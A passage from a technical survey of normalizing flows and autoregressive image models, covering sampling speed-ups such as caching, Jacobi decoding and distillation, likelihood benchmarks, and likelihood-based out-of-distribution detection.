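Kingma and colleagues also pointed out that an autoregressive model with Gaussian conditionals is a normalizing flow. Let μᵢ and σᵢ be the mean and standard deviation that the network predicts for element i from the earlier elements. To sample, the model draws zᵢ from a standard Gaussian and computes

xᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢ · zᵢ

As long as every σᵢ is positive, this can be undone:

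zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

The second equation maps data to noise, as the function f of a flow does. Since μᵢ and σᵢ depend only on earlier elements, the Jacobian is triangular, with 1/σᵢ on its diagonal, and its log-determinant is −Σ ln σᵢ. Adding this to the log-density of z gives the same result as summing the logarithms of the Gaussian conditionals.

Here is an example with three variables, in which simple rules replace the network:

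| Element | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ | x₁ | 0.5 |
| x₃ | x₁ + x₂ | 1 + \|x₁\| |

To score x = (3, 2, 7), we can fill in all the rules at once, because every x is available. The means are 1, 3 and 5, and the standard deviations are 2, 0.5 and 4. This gives

z = ((3 − 1)/2, (2 − 3)/0.5, (7 − 5)/4) = (1, −2, 0.5)

The log-density of z is −1.5 × ln(2π) − (1² + 2² + 0.5²)/2 = −2.757 − 2.625. The log-determinant is −(ln 2 + ln 0.5 + ln 4) = −1.386. The total is log p(x) = −6.768.

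To sample, we start from z = (1, −2, 0.5) and have to go in order:

1. x₁ = 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.
2. The mean of x₂ is now available and equals 3, so x₂ = 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2.
3. The mean and standard deviation of x₃ are now available and equal 5 and 4, so x₃ = 5 + 4 × 0.5 = 7.

Papamakarios and colleagues extend the equivalence to all autoregressive models of continuous variables. For conditionals of any shape, zᵢ is the probability that the conditional assigns to values below xᵢ, which is always uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A PixelCNN does not quite fit this description, because its pixel values are whole numbers and a range of noise values produces the same pixel value. But it is sampled by the same procedure, and just as slowly.

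### Masked and inverse autoregressive flows

An autoregressive model written as a flow can be one layer of a larger flow, and the masked autoregressive flow (MAF) stacks several such layers. The first model turns the data into noise, the second models any structure left in that noise, and so on, usually with the order of the elements reversed each time. A single layer with Gaussian conditionals can give each element's conditional distribution only one peak, but a stack of five layers was able to learn conditionals with several peaks. The stack also learned the two-variable example above in the order in which a single layer had failed.

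Each layer of a MAF is a masked network, so the flow scores an input in one pass. Sampling takes D passes, because μᵢ and σᵢ depend on data values that the flow has not generated yet.

The inverse autoregressive flow (IAF), introduced by Kingma and colleagues, computes μᵢ and σᵢ from the earlier noise values instead. The sampler draws all the noise at the start, so it can compute every element in parallel. If the rules in the table used z₁ and z₂ in place of x₁ and x₂, the noise (1, −2, 0.5) would give x = (3, 0, 0) in one step. But an input that the model didn't generate has to be scored one element at a time. Given only x = (3, 0, 0), we need z₁ before we can find z₂, and both before we can find z₃.

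An IAF samples quickly, and it can score its own samples quickly because it already has the noise that produced them. Kingma and colleagues designed it for variational autoencoders, where the flow only has to score its own samples. But a detector has to score inputs from outside, and maximum-likelihood training has to score every real training image. Scoring these would take an IAF D passes per image. Kobyzev and colleagues repeat the usual advice to choose an IAF for fast sampling and a MAF for fast density estimation.

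Slow sampling matters less when D is small. Stienen and Verheyen (2021), in *Phase Space Sampling and Inference from Weighted Events with Autoregressive Flows*, trained a flow with six masked layers to generate simulated particle collisions, each described by 14 numbers. Each layer needs 14 network calls, so generating one collision takes 84. A 32 × 32 RGB image has 3,072 values, so the same six layers would need 18,432 calls.

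### Coupling layers as the two-block case

A coupling layer is an autoregressive layer with only two blocks, the part it copies and the part it transforms. No element's transformation depends on other elements in the same block, so a single network call is enough in either direction.

A coupling layer is fast but less flexible than an autoregressive layer. It ignores the dependencies within each block, while an autoregressive layer can adjust each element using all the earlier ones. Papamakarios and colleagues show that, for an input with D elements, a stack of D coupling layers can match any autoregressive layer if each transforms the next element, but the stack then takes D steps both to score an input and to generate a sample.

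*Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) compared the two kinds of layer on seven datasets. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the test data in nats (higher is better) for the better of each model's 5-layer and 10-layer versions. Values from different rows are not comparable.

| Dataset | Contents | D | Real NVP | MAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | household electricity use | 6 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
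| GAS | chemical sensor readings | 8 | 8.33 | 10.08 |
| HEPMASS | particle collisions | 21 | −18.71 | −17.70 |
| MINIBOONE | neutrino measurements | 43 | −13.55 | −11.75 |
| BSDS300 | small patches of grey photographs | 63 | 153.28 | 155.69 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 784 | −1323.2 | −1300.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 3,072 | 2576 | 3049 |

MAF also outperformed Real NVP in every comparison between versions with the same number of layers, even though Real NVP had about 1.3 to 2 times as many parameters as a comparable MAF. In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019), Papamakarios writes that MAF was the state of the art in general-purpose density estimation when it was introduced.

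Using a more flexible distribution for each conditional sometimes improved the fit more than adding layers. A single masked layer with a mixture of ten Gaussians for each conditional did better than any MAF on POWER, HEPMASS and MNIST, but it did worse than one multivariate Gaussian on CIFAR-10.

The comparison of layer types does not show that MAF is the better image model, because the design of the networks mattered more for images than the choice between coupling and autoregressive layers. Both flows in the comparison used general-purpose networks that ignored the layout of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, this Real NVP scored 4.53 bits per dimension and the best MAF scored 4.31, but the original convolutional Real NVP had done better, at 3.49.

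Designers can also choose a layer between coupling and fully autoregressive. A layer that splits the input into K blocks and transforms each block using all the earlier ones needs K − 1 network calls in its slow direction. With K = 2, it is a coupling layer and needs one call. With one block for each value of a 32 × 32 colour image, it needs 3,071. All of these layers are invertible and make valid flows, so a flow does not necessarily sample quickly. Sampling speed depends on how many blocks must be computed one after another, and on whether that happens during scoring or sampling.

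## Ways to speed up sequential sampling

Some methods speed up a sequential sampler without changing what it generates, either by storing intermediate results or by starting from a guess for all the elements at once and correcting it. Others replace the sampler with a second network that approximates its output in one or a few passes, which is much faster but changes the distribution of the samples.

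### Caching

In *Fast Generation for Convolutional Autoregressive Models*, Ramachandran, Paine and colleagues (2017) report that the simplest sampling code, without a cache, took more than 11 minutes to generate 16 images of 32 × 32 pixels with PixelCNN++ on a Tesla K40 graphics card. Their faster version stores the hidden values from each call and reuses them in later calls.

The method is easiest to follow in WaveNet, an autoregressive model of raw audio. Each WaveNet layer combines its current input with its input from a fixed number of steps earlier. This number, the dilation, grows from layer to layer, and each layer has a queue as long as its dilation. In a layer with a dilation of 4, one sampling step works as follows:

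1. Take the oldest entry, the layer's input from four steps ago, off the front of the queue.
2. Combine it with the current input to compute the layer's output.
3. Put the current input at the back of the queue.
4. Pass the output to the next layer, where it becomes the current input.

In a network with L layers, queues reduce the work for one new audio value from on the order of 2^L operations to on the order of L. For ten layers, that is a drop from roughly 1,000 operations to 10. In PixelCNN++, the queues hold whole rows of hidden values and drop the oldest row each time the model finishes a row of pixels. Layers that work at a reduced resolution update their queues only every few steps.

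Caching made WaveNet up to 21 times faster when it generated one clip at a time, and the gain grew with the number of layers. For PixelCNN++, the largest speed-up was 183 times, with gains of about two orders of magnitude for batches of 128 and 256 images. Larger batches gain more because they use hardware capacity that cached steps leave idle. With small batches, the benefit can nearly disappear. *Accelerating Feedforward Computation via Parallel Nonlinear Equation Solving* (Song, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on a newer graphics card, caching made PixelCNN++ only 1.5 times faster for 16 handwritten digits and 1.7 times faster for four CIFAR-10 images.

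### Solving for all elements at once

Caching leaves the number of steps unchanged. Song and colleagues reduced it by treating sampling as a system of equations. Suppose the program draws all the random numbers, u, before it starts. Each element is then a fixed function of u and the earlier elements:

x₁ = h₁(u)

x₂ = h₂(u, x₁)

…

x_T = h_T(u, x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The system is triangular because the equation for each element contains only that element and earlier ones. Ordinary sampling solves the equations from top to bottom, which is one sweep of a numerical method called Gauss–Seidel iteration. The Jacobi method instead starts with a guess for every element. In each round, it evaluates all the right-hand sides in parallel, using the values from the previous round. With a masked network, one round takes about as much computation as scoring one input.

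The Jacobi method reaches exactly the sequential answer in at most T rounds, whatever the initial guess. The proof is by induction. The first equation depends only on u, so x₁ is correct after round 1. If the first k elements are correct after round k, then the equations for elements 1 to k + 1 all receive correct inputs in round k + 1, so those elements are correct after that round. Every element is therefore correct after T rounds. The program can also stop as soon as a round changes nothing, because the values then satisfy every equation and a triangular system has only one solution.

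The table shows two systems of four variables with the random numbers already filled in. Both have the solution (2, 3, 1, 4).

| Round | System A: x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁ + 1, x₃ = 2x₁ − 3, x₄ = x₂ + x₃ | System B: x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁ + 1, x₃ = x₂ − 2, x₄ = x₃ + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (2, 1, −3, 0) | (2, 1, −2, 3) |
| 2 | (2, 3, 1, −2) | (2, 3, −1, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 3, 1, 4) | (2, 3, 1, 2) |
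| 4 | (2, 3, 1, 4) | (2, 3, 1, 4) |

System A needs three rounds because its longest chain of dependencies, from x₁ through x₂ to x₄, has three elements. In system B, every element depends on its immediate neighbour, so a correction moves only one place per round and the method saves nothing.

In a real image model, each pixel can depend on all the earlier ones, so the longest chain has T elements. The method still saves time if many of the dependencies are weak. Suppose each element equals w times the previous one plus noise. Each round then moves an error in the initial guess one place along and multiplies it by w. Reducing the errors to a thousandth of their original size takes three rounds if w is 0.1 and 66 if w is 0.9. Adjacent pixels in a photograph tend to be strongly related, which limits the gain.

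Song and colleagues obtained their largest speed-ups with MADE, the masked network of Germain and colleagues. Sampling became about 26 times faster on MNIST (from 0.343 to 0.013 seconds) and about 25 times faster on CIFAR-10 (from 3.026 to 0.119 seconds). MADE suits the method because ordinary sampling already runs the whole network at every step, so a Jacobi round takes no more computation than a sequential step. Judging by the speed-up, sampling on MNIST took about 30 rounds instead of 784 steps.

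PixelCNN++ gained less, partly because parallel rounds cannot use the cache, so Song and colleagues also tested two hybrids. GS-Jacobi works through blocks of rows in order and runs Jacobi rounds inside each block. Jacobi-GS updates all rows in parallel but goes through the pixels of each row in order. The table gives the time in seconds for a batch of 16 MNIST images or four CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
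|---|---|---|
| Sequential, no cache | 12.15 | 30.95 |
| Sequential with cache | 8.23 | 17.76 |
| Jacobi | 1.94 | 26.16 |
| GS-Jacobi | 1.86 | 14.84 |
| Jacobi-GS | 5.95 | 14.76 |

The best hybrid was 6.5 times faster than uncached sampling on MNIST but only 2.1 times faster on CIFAR-10. Compared with cached sampling, it was 4.4 times faster on MNIST and 1.2 times faster on CIFAR-10. Plain Jacobi was slower than cached sampling on CIFAR-10. These times may be slightly optimistic because timing stopped when an image came within 0.01 of the known sequential result. In practice, that result is not available, so the program has to stop when successive rounds barely differ.

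### Distillation into a parallel sampler

Parallel WaveNet, which van den Oord and colleagues presented in 2018, removes the sequential steps by training a second model. The original WaveNet (the teacher) is fast only at scoring. The new model (the student) is an inverse autoregressive flow, which is fast at generating audio and at scoring its own samples. Training uses only these fast operations:

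1. Draw noise and let the student turn it into audio in parallel. The student also returns log q(x), the log-density it gives to its own sample.
2. Let the teacher compute its own log-density, log p(x), for the same audio in one pass.
3. Adjust the student to reduce the average of log q(x) − log p(x).

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL[q ‖ p]. Maximum likelihood minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction. The direction affects coverage, which is how much of the training distribution the samples reach. Suppose the teacher produces two kinds of sound with equal probability, and the student produces only one of them, but perfectly. The student's loss is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Under maximum likelihood, the same omission would make the loss infinite. A distilled student can therefore sound convincing and still miss part of what the teacher can generate.

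Song and colleagues note that distillation may change the distribution of samples, whereas Jacobi iteration run to convergence returns the same samples as the original model. Distillation also requires a second round of training, and a detector still needs the original model for fast scoring.

### TarFlow

Interest in fast inversion grew after Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, introduced TarFlow, a masked autoregressive flow built from transformers. It fits images much better than earlier flows. To map an image to noise, it works as follows:

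1. Cut the image into square patches and arrange them in a sequence. A 128 × 128 colour image cut into 4 × 4 patches gives 1,024 patches of 48 values each.
2. Run a transformer with causal attention over the sequence. For each patch, it returns a shift μᵢ and a log-scale αᵢ that depend only on earlier patches.
3. Leave the first patch unchanged and compute zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) · exp(−αᵢ) for the others.
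4. Reverse the order of the patches and repeat with the next block, typically for eight blocks.

Reversing the order lets every patch depend on patches both before and after it. Zhai and colleagues measured sample quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using features from an image classifier, with lower values being better. Putting all the transformer layers into a single block, where information could flow in only one direction, gave an FID of 267, no better than a random guess, while using two blocks gave a far lower FID.

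They also tested whether the autoregressive design was necessary by using similar transformers in coupling layers, which would have allowed sampling in one pass. This change raised FID from 5.7 to 20.4 on 64 × 64 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the slower autoregressive version produced much better images.

To generate an image, TarFlow inverts each block one patch at a time with xᵢ = zᵢ · exp(αᵢ) + μᵢ, so eight blocks of 1,024 patches take about 8,200 sequential steps. *Accelerate TarFlow Sampling with GS-Jacobi Iteration* (Liu and Qin, 2025) reports that generating 100 images of 128 × 128 pixels this way took about 213 seconds on one A800 graphics card.

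Liu and Qin found that Jacobi rounds solve most blocks quickly, but one or two blocks in each model converge slowly. With 30 rounds for every block, sampling was 2.3 times faster, but FID rose from 5.06 to 10.36. With 60 rounds, FID improved to 6.07, but almost none of the speed-up remained. For the slow blocks, they therefore split the sequence into segments and solved them in order, running Jacobi rounds within each segment. For the 128 × 128 model, they used eight segments with up to 32 rounds each in the slow block, and up to 10 rounds in each of the other seven blocks.

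| Model | FID, sequential | FID, GS-Jacobi | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet 128 × 128, with class labels | 5.06 | 5.09 | 4.5× |
| AFHQ 256 × 256 (animal faces) | 13.60 | 13.73 | 5.3× |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, no labels | 14.67 | 14.80 | 3.0× |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, with class labels | 4.42 | 4.43 | 2.5× |

For the first model, this plan needs at most 326 rounds instead of about 8,200 steps, but sampling is only 4.5 times faster. Each round processes many patches and cannot reuse stored results the way sequential sampling does.

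The initial guess matters more in practice than in the proof. The inverse contains exp(αᵢ), and a poor guess can make this term too large for the computer to represent. Starting every block from its own input made the 64 × 64 models fail. Liu and Qin avoided this by running training images through the flow and choosing for each block whether to start from its input or from a guess made almost entirely of zeros.

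Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Inference of Discrete Autoregressive Normalizing Flows by Selective Jacobi Decoding*, used a simpler rule. They ran the first block sequentially with a cache and the rest with Jacobi rounds. The first block starts from pure noise and has to establish the structure of the image, so they expected its patches to depend heavily on one another. To check this, they hid the five nearest earlier patches from each patch in turn, and the output of the first block changed much more than that of later blocks.

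Their sampler stopped updating each block once no value changed by more than 0.5 between rounds. On two L40S cards, the time per batch fell from 9.56 to 2.63 seconds on CIFAR-10 (3.6 times faster), from 9.57 to 2.04 seconds on CIFAR-100 (4.7 times) and from 186 to 41 seconds on AFHQ (4.5 times). FID rose from 9.71 to 10.20 on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed on the other two datasets. Using Jacobi rounds in every block on AFHQ took 219 seconds, longer than sequential sampling.

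In both studies, the first block is the slow one on AFHQ, but this is not true of every model. In Liu and Qin's 64 × 64 ImageNet models, the last block of the sampling process scored worst on their measure of convergence. It is therefore safer to measure each block than to assume that the first is the slowest.

### Learned inverses

*STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) redesigned TarFlow to generate larger images. It puts most of the layers in one deep block, followed by a few shallow ones. It also models the compressed representation of a pretrained autoencoder instead of pixels, so a 256 × 256 image becomes a 32 × 32 grid. On ImageNet at 256 × 256, its FID was 2.40, compared with 5.56 for a TarFlow of similar size. Sampling remained sequential, and Gu and colleagues describe its speed as "un-optimized", but it was faster than a comparable autoregressive model for batches larger than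 32.

*Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact inverse with a learned one. The method, BiFlow, trains a TarFlow-style model by maximum likelihood, freezes it, then uses it to map each training image to noise and records the output of every block. A second transformer learns to turn the noise back into the image, and its hidden layers are trained to match the recorded outputs in reverse order. This second network does not have to be invertible or causal, so it can process all the patches in parallel.

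Lu and colleagues timed several flows on one H200 graphics card, generating 256 × 256 ImageNet images in batches of 128. The times below are averages per image and include decoding where the model needs it. "Improved TarFlow" is their own version of TarFlow, which works on compressed images and has only 256 patches.

| Model | Parameters | Time per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| TarFlow | 1.3 billion | 3,452 ms | 5.56 |
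| STARFlow | 1.4 billion | 2,196 ms | 2.40 |
| Improved TarFlow, largest | 690 million | 403 ms | 4.54 |
| Improved TarFlow, smallest | 120 million | 132 ms | 6.83 |
| BiFlow | 133 million | 4.9 ms | 2.39 |

At these rates, a batch of 128 images takes over seven minutes with TarFlow and about 0.6 seconds with BiFlow. The fairest comparison is with the smallest improved TarFlow, which is nearly the same size as BiFlow. BiFlow is 27 times faster than that model, or 60 times faster excluding decoding. About a factor of four of this speedup comes from doing less arithmetic. TarFlow trains on noisy images, so it needs an extra pass to denoise its samples, and it runs twice per step to strengthen the effect of the class label. BiFlow learns both corrections during training. Most of the remaining speedup comes from processing the patches in parallel.

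The improvement in FID has a different cause, an added loss that compares features from pretrained image networks. In a test with only squared error as the loss, BiFlow reached an FID of 6.79, almost the same as the exact inverse. Adding the feature loss reduced this to 2.46. FID also compares features from a pretrained network, so this loss may improve the score more than the images.

Replacing the inverse also means that BiFlow's samples no longer follow the frozen flow's density, though the flow still gives an exact density for its compressed inputs.

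Other projects have distilled autoregressive flows in similar ways. *FARMER* (2025) starts the student as a copy of the teacher, removes the causal restriction on attention and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's steps in reverse. This cut the time per image by a factor of about 22, from 0.169 to 0.0076 seconds. *The Coupling Within* (2026) uses a TarFlow to train a flow-matching model, which turns noise into an image over several network evaluations. On 64 × 64 ImageNet, the student reached an FID of 1.78 with 31 evaluations, better than its teacher's 1.98, and 3.23 with seven. The paper also reports 32 times lower latency. Teacher and student often produced visibly different images from the same noise, so the student had learned to generate similar kinds of images without copying the teacher's mapping.

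In robotics, *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) distils an autoregressive flow into a student model that generates a whole sequence of actions in one pass. For models of discrete tokens, such as language models, *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) trains a parallel sampler that needs only a few steps.

Exact sampling from these flows is still sequential. *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (2026), which models molecules, runs TarFlow's transformer one element at a time with a cache. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (October 2026) describes the same step-by-step inverse. Jacobi methods make exact or nearly exact TarFlow sampling about two to five times faster. Sampling an image in a few milliseconds has so far required a learned approximation.

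## How closely each kind of model fits image data

For several years, autoregressive models fit photographs more closely than normalizing flows. Flows overtook them on ImageNet in 2021. TarFlow, the best-fitting flow since then, is also autoregressive.

### Published results

The table gives bits per dimension (lower is better) on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels (ImageNet32) or 64 × 64 pixels (ImageNet64). Results up to 2021 are historical, and later ones are recent.

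Gated PixelCNN is the 2016 version of PixelCNN without the blind spot. The Image Transformer and the Sparse Transformer are autoregressive models built from attention layers. VDM is a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise over many steps. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) trains a newer diffusion model. *Jet* (Kolesnikov, Pinto and Tschannen, 2024) puts transformers inside coupling layers. *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) improves a variational autoencoder called CR-NVAE.

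| Model | Year | Family | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | ImageNet64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real NVP | 2016 | coupling flow | 3.49 | 4.28 | 3.98 |
| Gated PixelCNN | 2016 | autoregressive | 3.03 | 3.83 | 3.57 |
| PixelCNN++ | 2017 | autoregressive | 2.92 | – | – |
| Glow | 2018 | coupling flow | 3.35 | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| Image Transformer | 2018 | autoregressive | 2.90 | 3.77 | – |
| Flow++ | 2019 | coupling flow | 3.08 | 3.86 | 3.69 |
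| Sparse Transformer | 2019 | autoregressive | – | – | 3.44 |
| DenseFlow | 2021 | coupling flow with noise padding | 2.98 | 3.63 | 3.35 |
| VDM | 2021 | diffusion | 2.65 | 3.72 | 3.40 |
| Jet | 2024 | coupling flow | – | 3.93 | 3.66 |
| TarFlow | 2024 | autoregressive flow | – | – | 2.99 |
| Shen and colleagues | 2025 | diffusion | 2.50 | 3.01 | 2.91 |
| Improved CR-NVAE | 2026 | variational autoencoder | 2.43 | – | – |

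The historical figures come from Grcić and colleagues, who collected them for comparison with DenseFlow, except for the Sparse Transformer's, which Zhai and colleagues list. Shen and colleagues also cite a score of 2.35 on CIFAR-10 for W-PCDM, an earlier diffusion model, which is lower than any score in the table.

TarFlow beats DenseFlow by 0.36 bits per dimension on ImageNet64, so it gives each colour value about 28% more probability on average. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, so the gap is 0.36 × 12,288 × ln 2, or about 3,066 nats per image. An ideal compressor would use about 5,146 bytes per image with DenseFlow and 4,593 with TarFlow, compared with 12,288 bytes uncompressed.

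### Why the scores are hard to compare

A flow's score on dequantized images is only a bound on the probability of the original whole-number image x. The exact probability is the flow's density integrated over the small cube of values that round down to x:

P(x) = ∫ p(x + u) du, where every element of u lies between 0 and 1

Nobody can compute this integral in thousands of dimensions. But for any distribution q(u | x) of noise within the cube,

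log P(x) ≥ E[log p(x + u) − log q(u | x)]

where E is the average over noise drawn from q. Uniform dequantization sets q to 1 everywhere, so the second term vanishes. Variational dequantization, the learned noise of Flow++, trains q to raise the bound. The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the model's own distribution of u within the cube, and it disappears when the two have the same shape.

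For example, a flow's density might rise in a straight line from 0 to 0.5 across the unit interval for a single pixel value, so p(x + u) = 0.5u. The true probability of that value is the area under the line, 0.25, which corresponds to 2 bits. Uniform noise gives an average of 2.44 bits, because the negative logarithm is large for draws near zero, where the density is low. Noise with density q(u) = 2u gives p/q = 0.25 at every point and therefore exactly 2 bits.

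DenseFlow and Flow++ use variational dequantization, which learns the noise it adds, whereas Jet and TarFlow use uniform noise. TarFlow's lead over DenseFlow therefore does not come from a more favourable dequantization method. Shen and colleagues point out that learning the noise adds an optimization stage that takes a lot of compute and is hard to train well.

The figures reported for diffusion models and variational autoencoders are also bounds, and the choice of bound can affect the figure more than the choice of model. Shen and colleagues evaluated their diffusion model with the usual bound and one they derived. The usual bound gave 2.69 on CIFAR-10 and 3.53 on ImageNet32, and theirs gave 2.50 and 3.01. The 0.52-bit difference on ImageNet32 is larger than the gap between Real NVP and Gated PixelCNN.

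The paper attributes the difference to the usual bound's assumption that pixels are independent given a slightly noisy version of the image. But its derivation neglects an error that vanishes only as the starting noise approaches zero, and the model's score improves as that noise increases. Still, a lossless compressor built on the model needed 2.57 bits per value on CIFAR-10, which is better than the usual bound implies. The figures from the usual bound are safer for comparison with VDM. By that measure, the new model is slightly worse than VDM on CIFAR-10, although it trained for 300,000 steps, compared with VDM's 10 million.

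Some diffusion likelihoods also depend on a numerical approximation. *StAD* (2026) compares two ways of estimating the same model's likelihood and finds that the average estimates differ by about 0.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on ImageNet32.

The ImageNet32 column mixes two versions of the dataset. Shen and colleagues list the diffusion model i-DODE at 3.69 on the original release and 3.44 on a newer, anti-aliased one. Anti-aliasing smooths away fine detail when an image is shrunk, which leaves less to predict. VDM's 3.72 is for the original release, while Shen and colleagues' 3.01 is for the newer one. The published comparisons also contain copying errors. For example, Zhai and colleagues list 3.83 as PixelCNN's score on ImageNet64, but Grcić and colleagues list it as the ImageNet32 score.

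Training compute also differs widely. DenseFlow took about 310 hours on one graphics card to reach 3.63 on ImageNet32. VFlow, an earlier flow that adds noise channels only at the input, took about 1,440 hours on 16 cards and reached 3.83, though it had 38 million parameters and DenseFlow had 130 million. Zhai and colleagues trained the TarFlow in the table on 32 cards for up to two weeks.

Extra data can also lower a score. Jet overfits the standard ImageNet training set, so Kolesnikov and colleagues first trained it on a collection more than ten times as large. This improved its ImageNet64 score from 3.66 to 3.58 and let it reach 3.02 on CIFAR-10. The improved CR-NVAE's score of 2.43 relies on data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

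Kolesnikov and colleagues warn that rounding in low-precision arithmetic erases much of the dequantization noise, which makes the likelihood look better than it is. They split and merged the data at full precision to avoid this.

### Why autoregressive models led for so long

An autoregressive model can give each pixel value a distribution of almost any shape. At the edge of an object, for example, the next pixel may be either dark or light but is unlikely to be in between. PixelCNN++ can predict a distribution with two peaks in one step. An affine coupling layer can only shift and scale its inputs, so a flow built from these layers needs many of them to produce two peaks. Autoregressive models of whole-number pixel values also avoid the loss in likelihood from dequantization.

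The network that makes the predictions is also nearly unrestricted because, unlike every layer of a flow, it doesn't have to preserve information. Shirvani (2026) concludes in the survey *Image Generation Models* that flows are restricted in design because they must be invertible and have a Jacobian determinant that is easy to compute, and that these constraints can make them require a lot of computation at high resolution.

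Part of the gap, however, came from the networks inside the flows. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that transformers fit ImageNet64 clearly better than convolutional networks for the same training computation. Deepening the networks also helped more than adding coupling layers. A flow with 32 coupling layers and four transformer blocks per layer did much better than one with 128 layers and one block per layer, using roughly the same computation. Two components of Glow, its activation normalization and its learned channel mixing, were no longer useful. The test model scored 3.720 without them and 3.733 with both.

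Jet still fits ImageNet64 less well than the Sparse Transformer, so a better network was not enough to match it in that design. DenseFlow fits ImageNet64 better than the Sparse Transformer, with the help of noise padding and variational dequantization, but it fits CIFAR-10 slightly less well than PixelCNN++.

### Transformer flows and their sampling cost

TarFlow scores 2.99 bits per dimension on ImageNet64, 0.45 better than the Sparse Transformer, so flows no longer trail autoregressive models on this dataset. But TarFlow caught up by adopting the autoregressive design, which also makes its sampling slow. Zhai and colleagues report that generating a batch of 32 images of this size takes about two minutes on an A100 GPU, even with a cache. Jacobi decoding speeds up sampling, but in the AFHQ model that Zhang and colleagues tested, the first block still took 1,023 sequential steps, while each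 of the others converged in fewer than seven rounds on average.

The two-minute figure and the 2.99 score come from different models. When Zhai and colleagues tried to sample from flows trained with uniform noise, they had constant numerical problems and got no sensible images. They suspect that such narrow noise forces the flow to stretch space too strongly. For generation, they trained separate models with Gaussian noise about 22 times as wide. These models learn the density of visibly noisy images, which does not convert easily into bits per dimension for clean ones. The published TarFlow results therefore include no single model with both a record likelihood and usable samples.

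Later work on this kind of flow has concentrated on sample quality. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) finds that training with too little noise produces images with rich texture but poor overall structure, while too much noise improves structure but blurs detail. The paper therefore trains one flow on a range of noise levels. The flow generates a very noisy image patch by patch, then denoises all the patches in parallel at each of five to ten steps. The paper's main comparisons use FID instead of bits per dimension.

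If a flow has to generate images in one pass, the relevant scores are those of coupling flows. Kolesnikov and colleagues describe Jet as the state of the art in that class, but they compare it only with Flow++. On ImageNet64, DenseFlow scores 3.35, which is better than Jet's 3.66 and the 3.58 that Jet reached with extra data. Flow maps, which are fast diffusion-style models, need only a few steps to generate a sample, but *Normalizing Flow Maps* notes that computing their likelihoods still takes a lot of computation.

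### Whether a better fit improves detection

It seems natural that a more accurate density model would also be a better detector. Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022), in *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this idea with Glow and Real NVP. Their method judges a group of inputs at once, all of which are either inliers or outliers:

1. Map the group, usually five or ten images, to noise with the flow.
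2. Project the results onto random directions, so that each image becomes one number per direction.
3. For each direction, measure the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of these numbers and a reference distribution. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
4. Average the statistic over all directions, and flag the group if the average is high.

The one-sample version uses a standard Gaussian as the reference. The two-sample version uses training images mapped through the same flow, which accounts for cases where the flow does not make them exactly Gaussian.

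Jiang and colleagues then varied the flow's size and training length. They used groups of ten images from CIFAR-10, CelebA (celebrity faces) and SVHN (photos of house numbers), among other datasets. The table gives the AUROC of smaller and larger flows, with the one-sample result first. In both rows, the larger flow generated visibly better images.

| Flow | Inliers | Outliers | Smaller flow | Larger flow |
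|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.95 |
| Real NVP | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.88, 0.88 |

Longer training improved detection for most pairs of datasets. The larger Real NVP trained on CelebA improved from 0.78 after 10 epochs (passes through the training data) to 0.88 after 200. But the larger Glow trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.96 after five epochs to 0.84 after 200 at detecting SVHN in the two-sample version. In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues chose how long to train based on detection performance on validation data, and the best choice for a small Glow on CIFAR-10 was two epochs.

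The study concludes that model accuracy and detection performance are not always positively correlated. But it judges accuracy by how realistic the generated images look, and it does not report bits per dimension for these models. The two Glow models even produced similar histograms of log-likelihood. The study is therefore good evidence against choosing a detector by how its samples look, but weaker evidence about likelihood.

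The two-sample test worked much better with a flow when Jiang and colleagues used SVHN as the inliers and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. AUROC was 0.62 when they ran the test directly on pixels, 0.98 with Real NVP and 0.99 with Glow.

One explanation is that detection depends on the order of the scores and the distance between them, not on how accurate each score is. Suppose a poor model gives inliers an average of 3.5 bits per dimension and outliers 4.5, while a better model gives them 3.0 and 3.2. If the spread within each group is the same for both models, the better model detects outliers less reliably, because the distance between the groups has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.2. Maximum likelihood training improves the scores on inliers but does not preserve that distance, since the training data includes no outliers.

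## Why raw likelihood can rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones

For some pairs of datasets, a model trained on one gives higher likelihoods to data from the other than to the kind of data it learned from. Nalisnick and colleagues reported this in 2018 for flows, autoregressive models and variational autoencoders. On such pairs, a detector that flags low likelihoods does worse than guessing.

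### The results for Glow and PixelCNN

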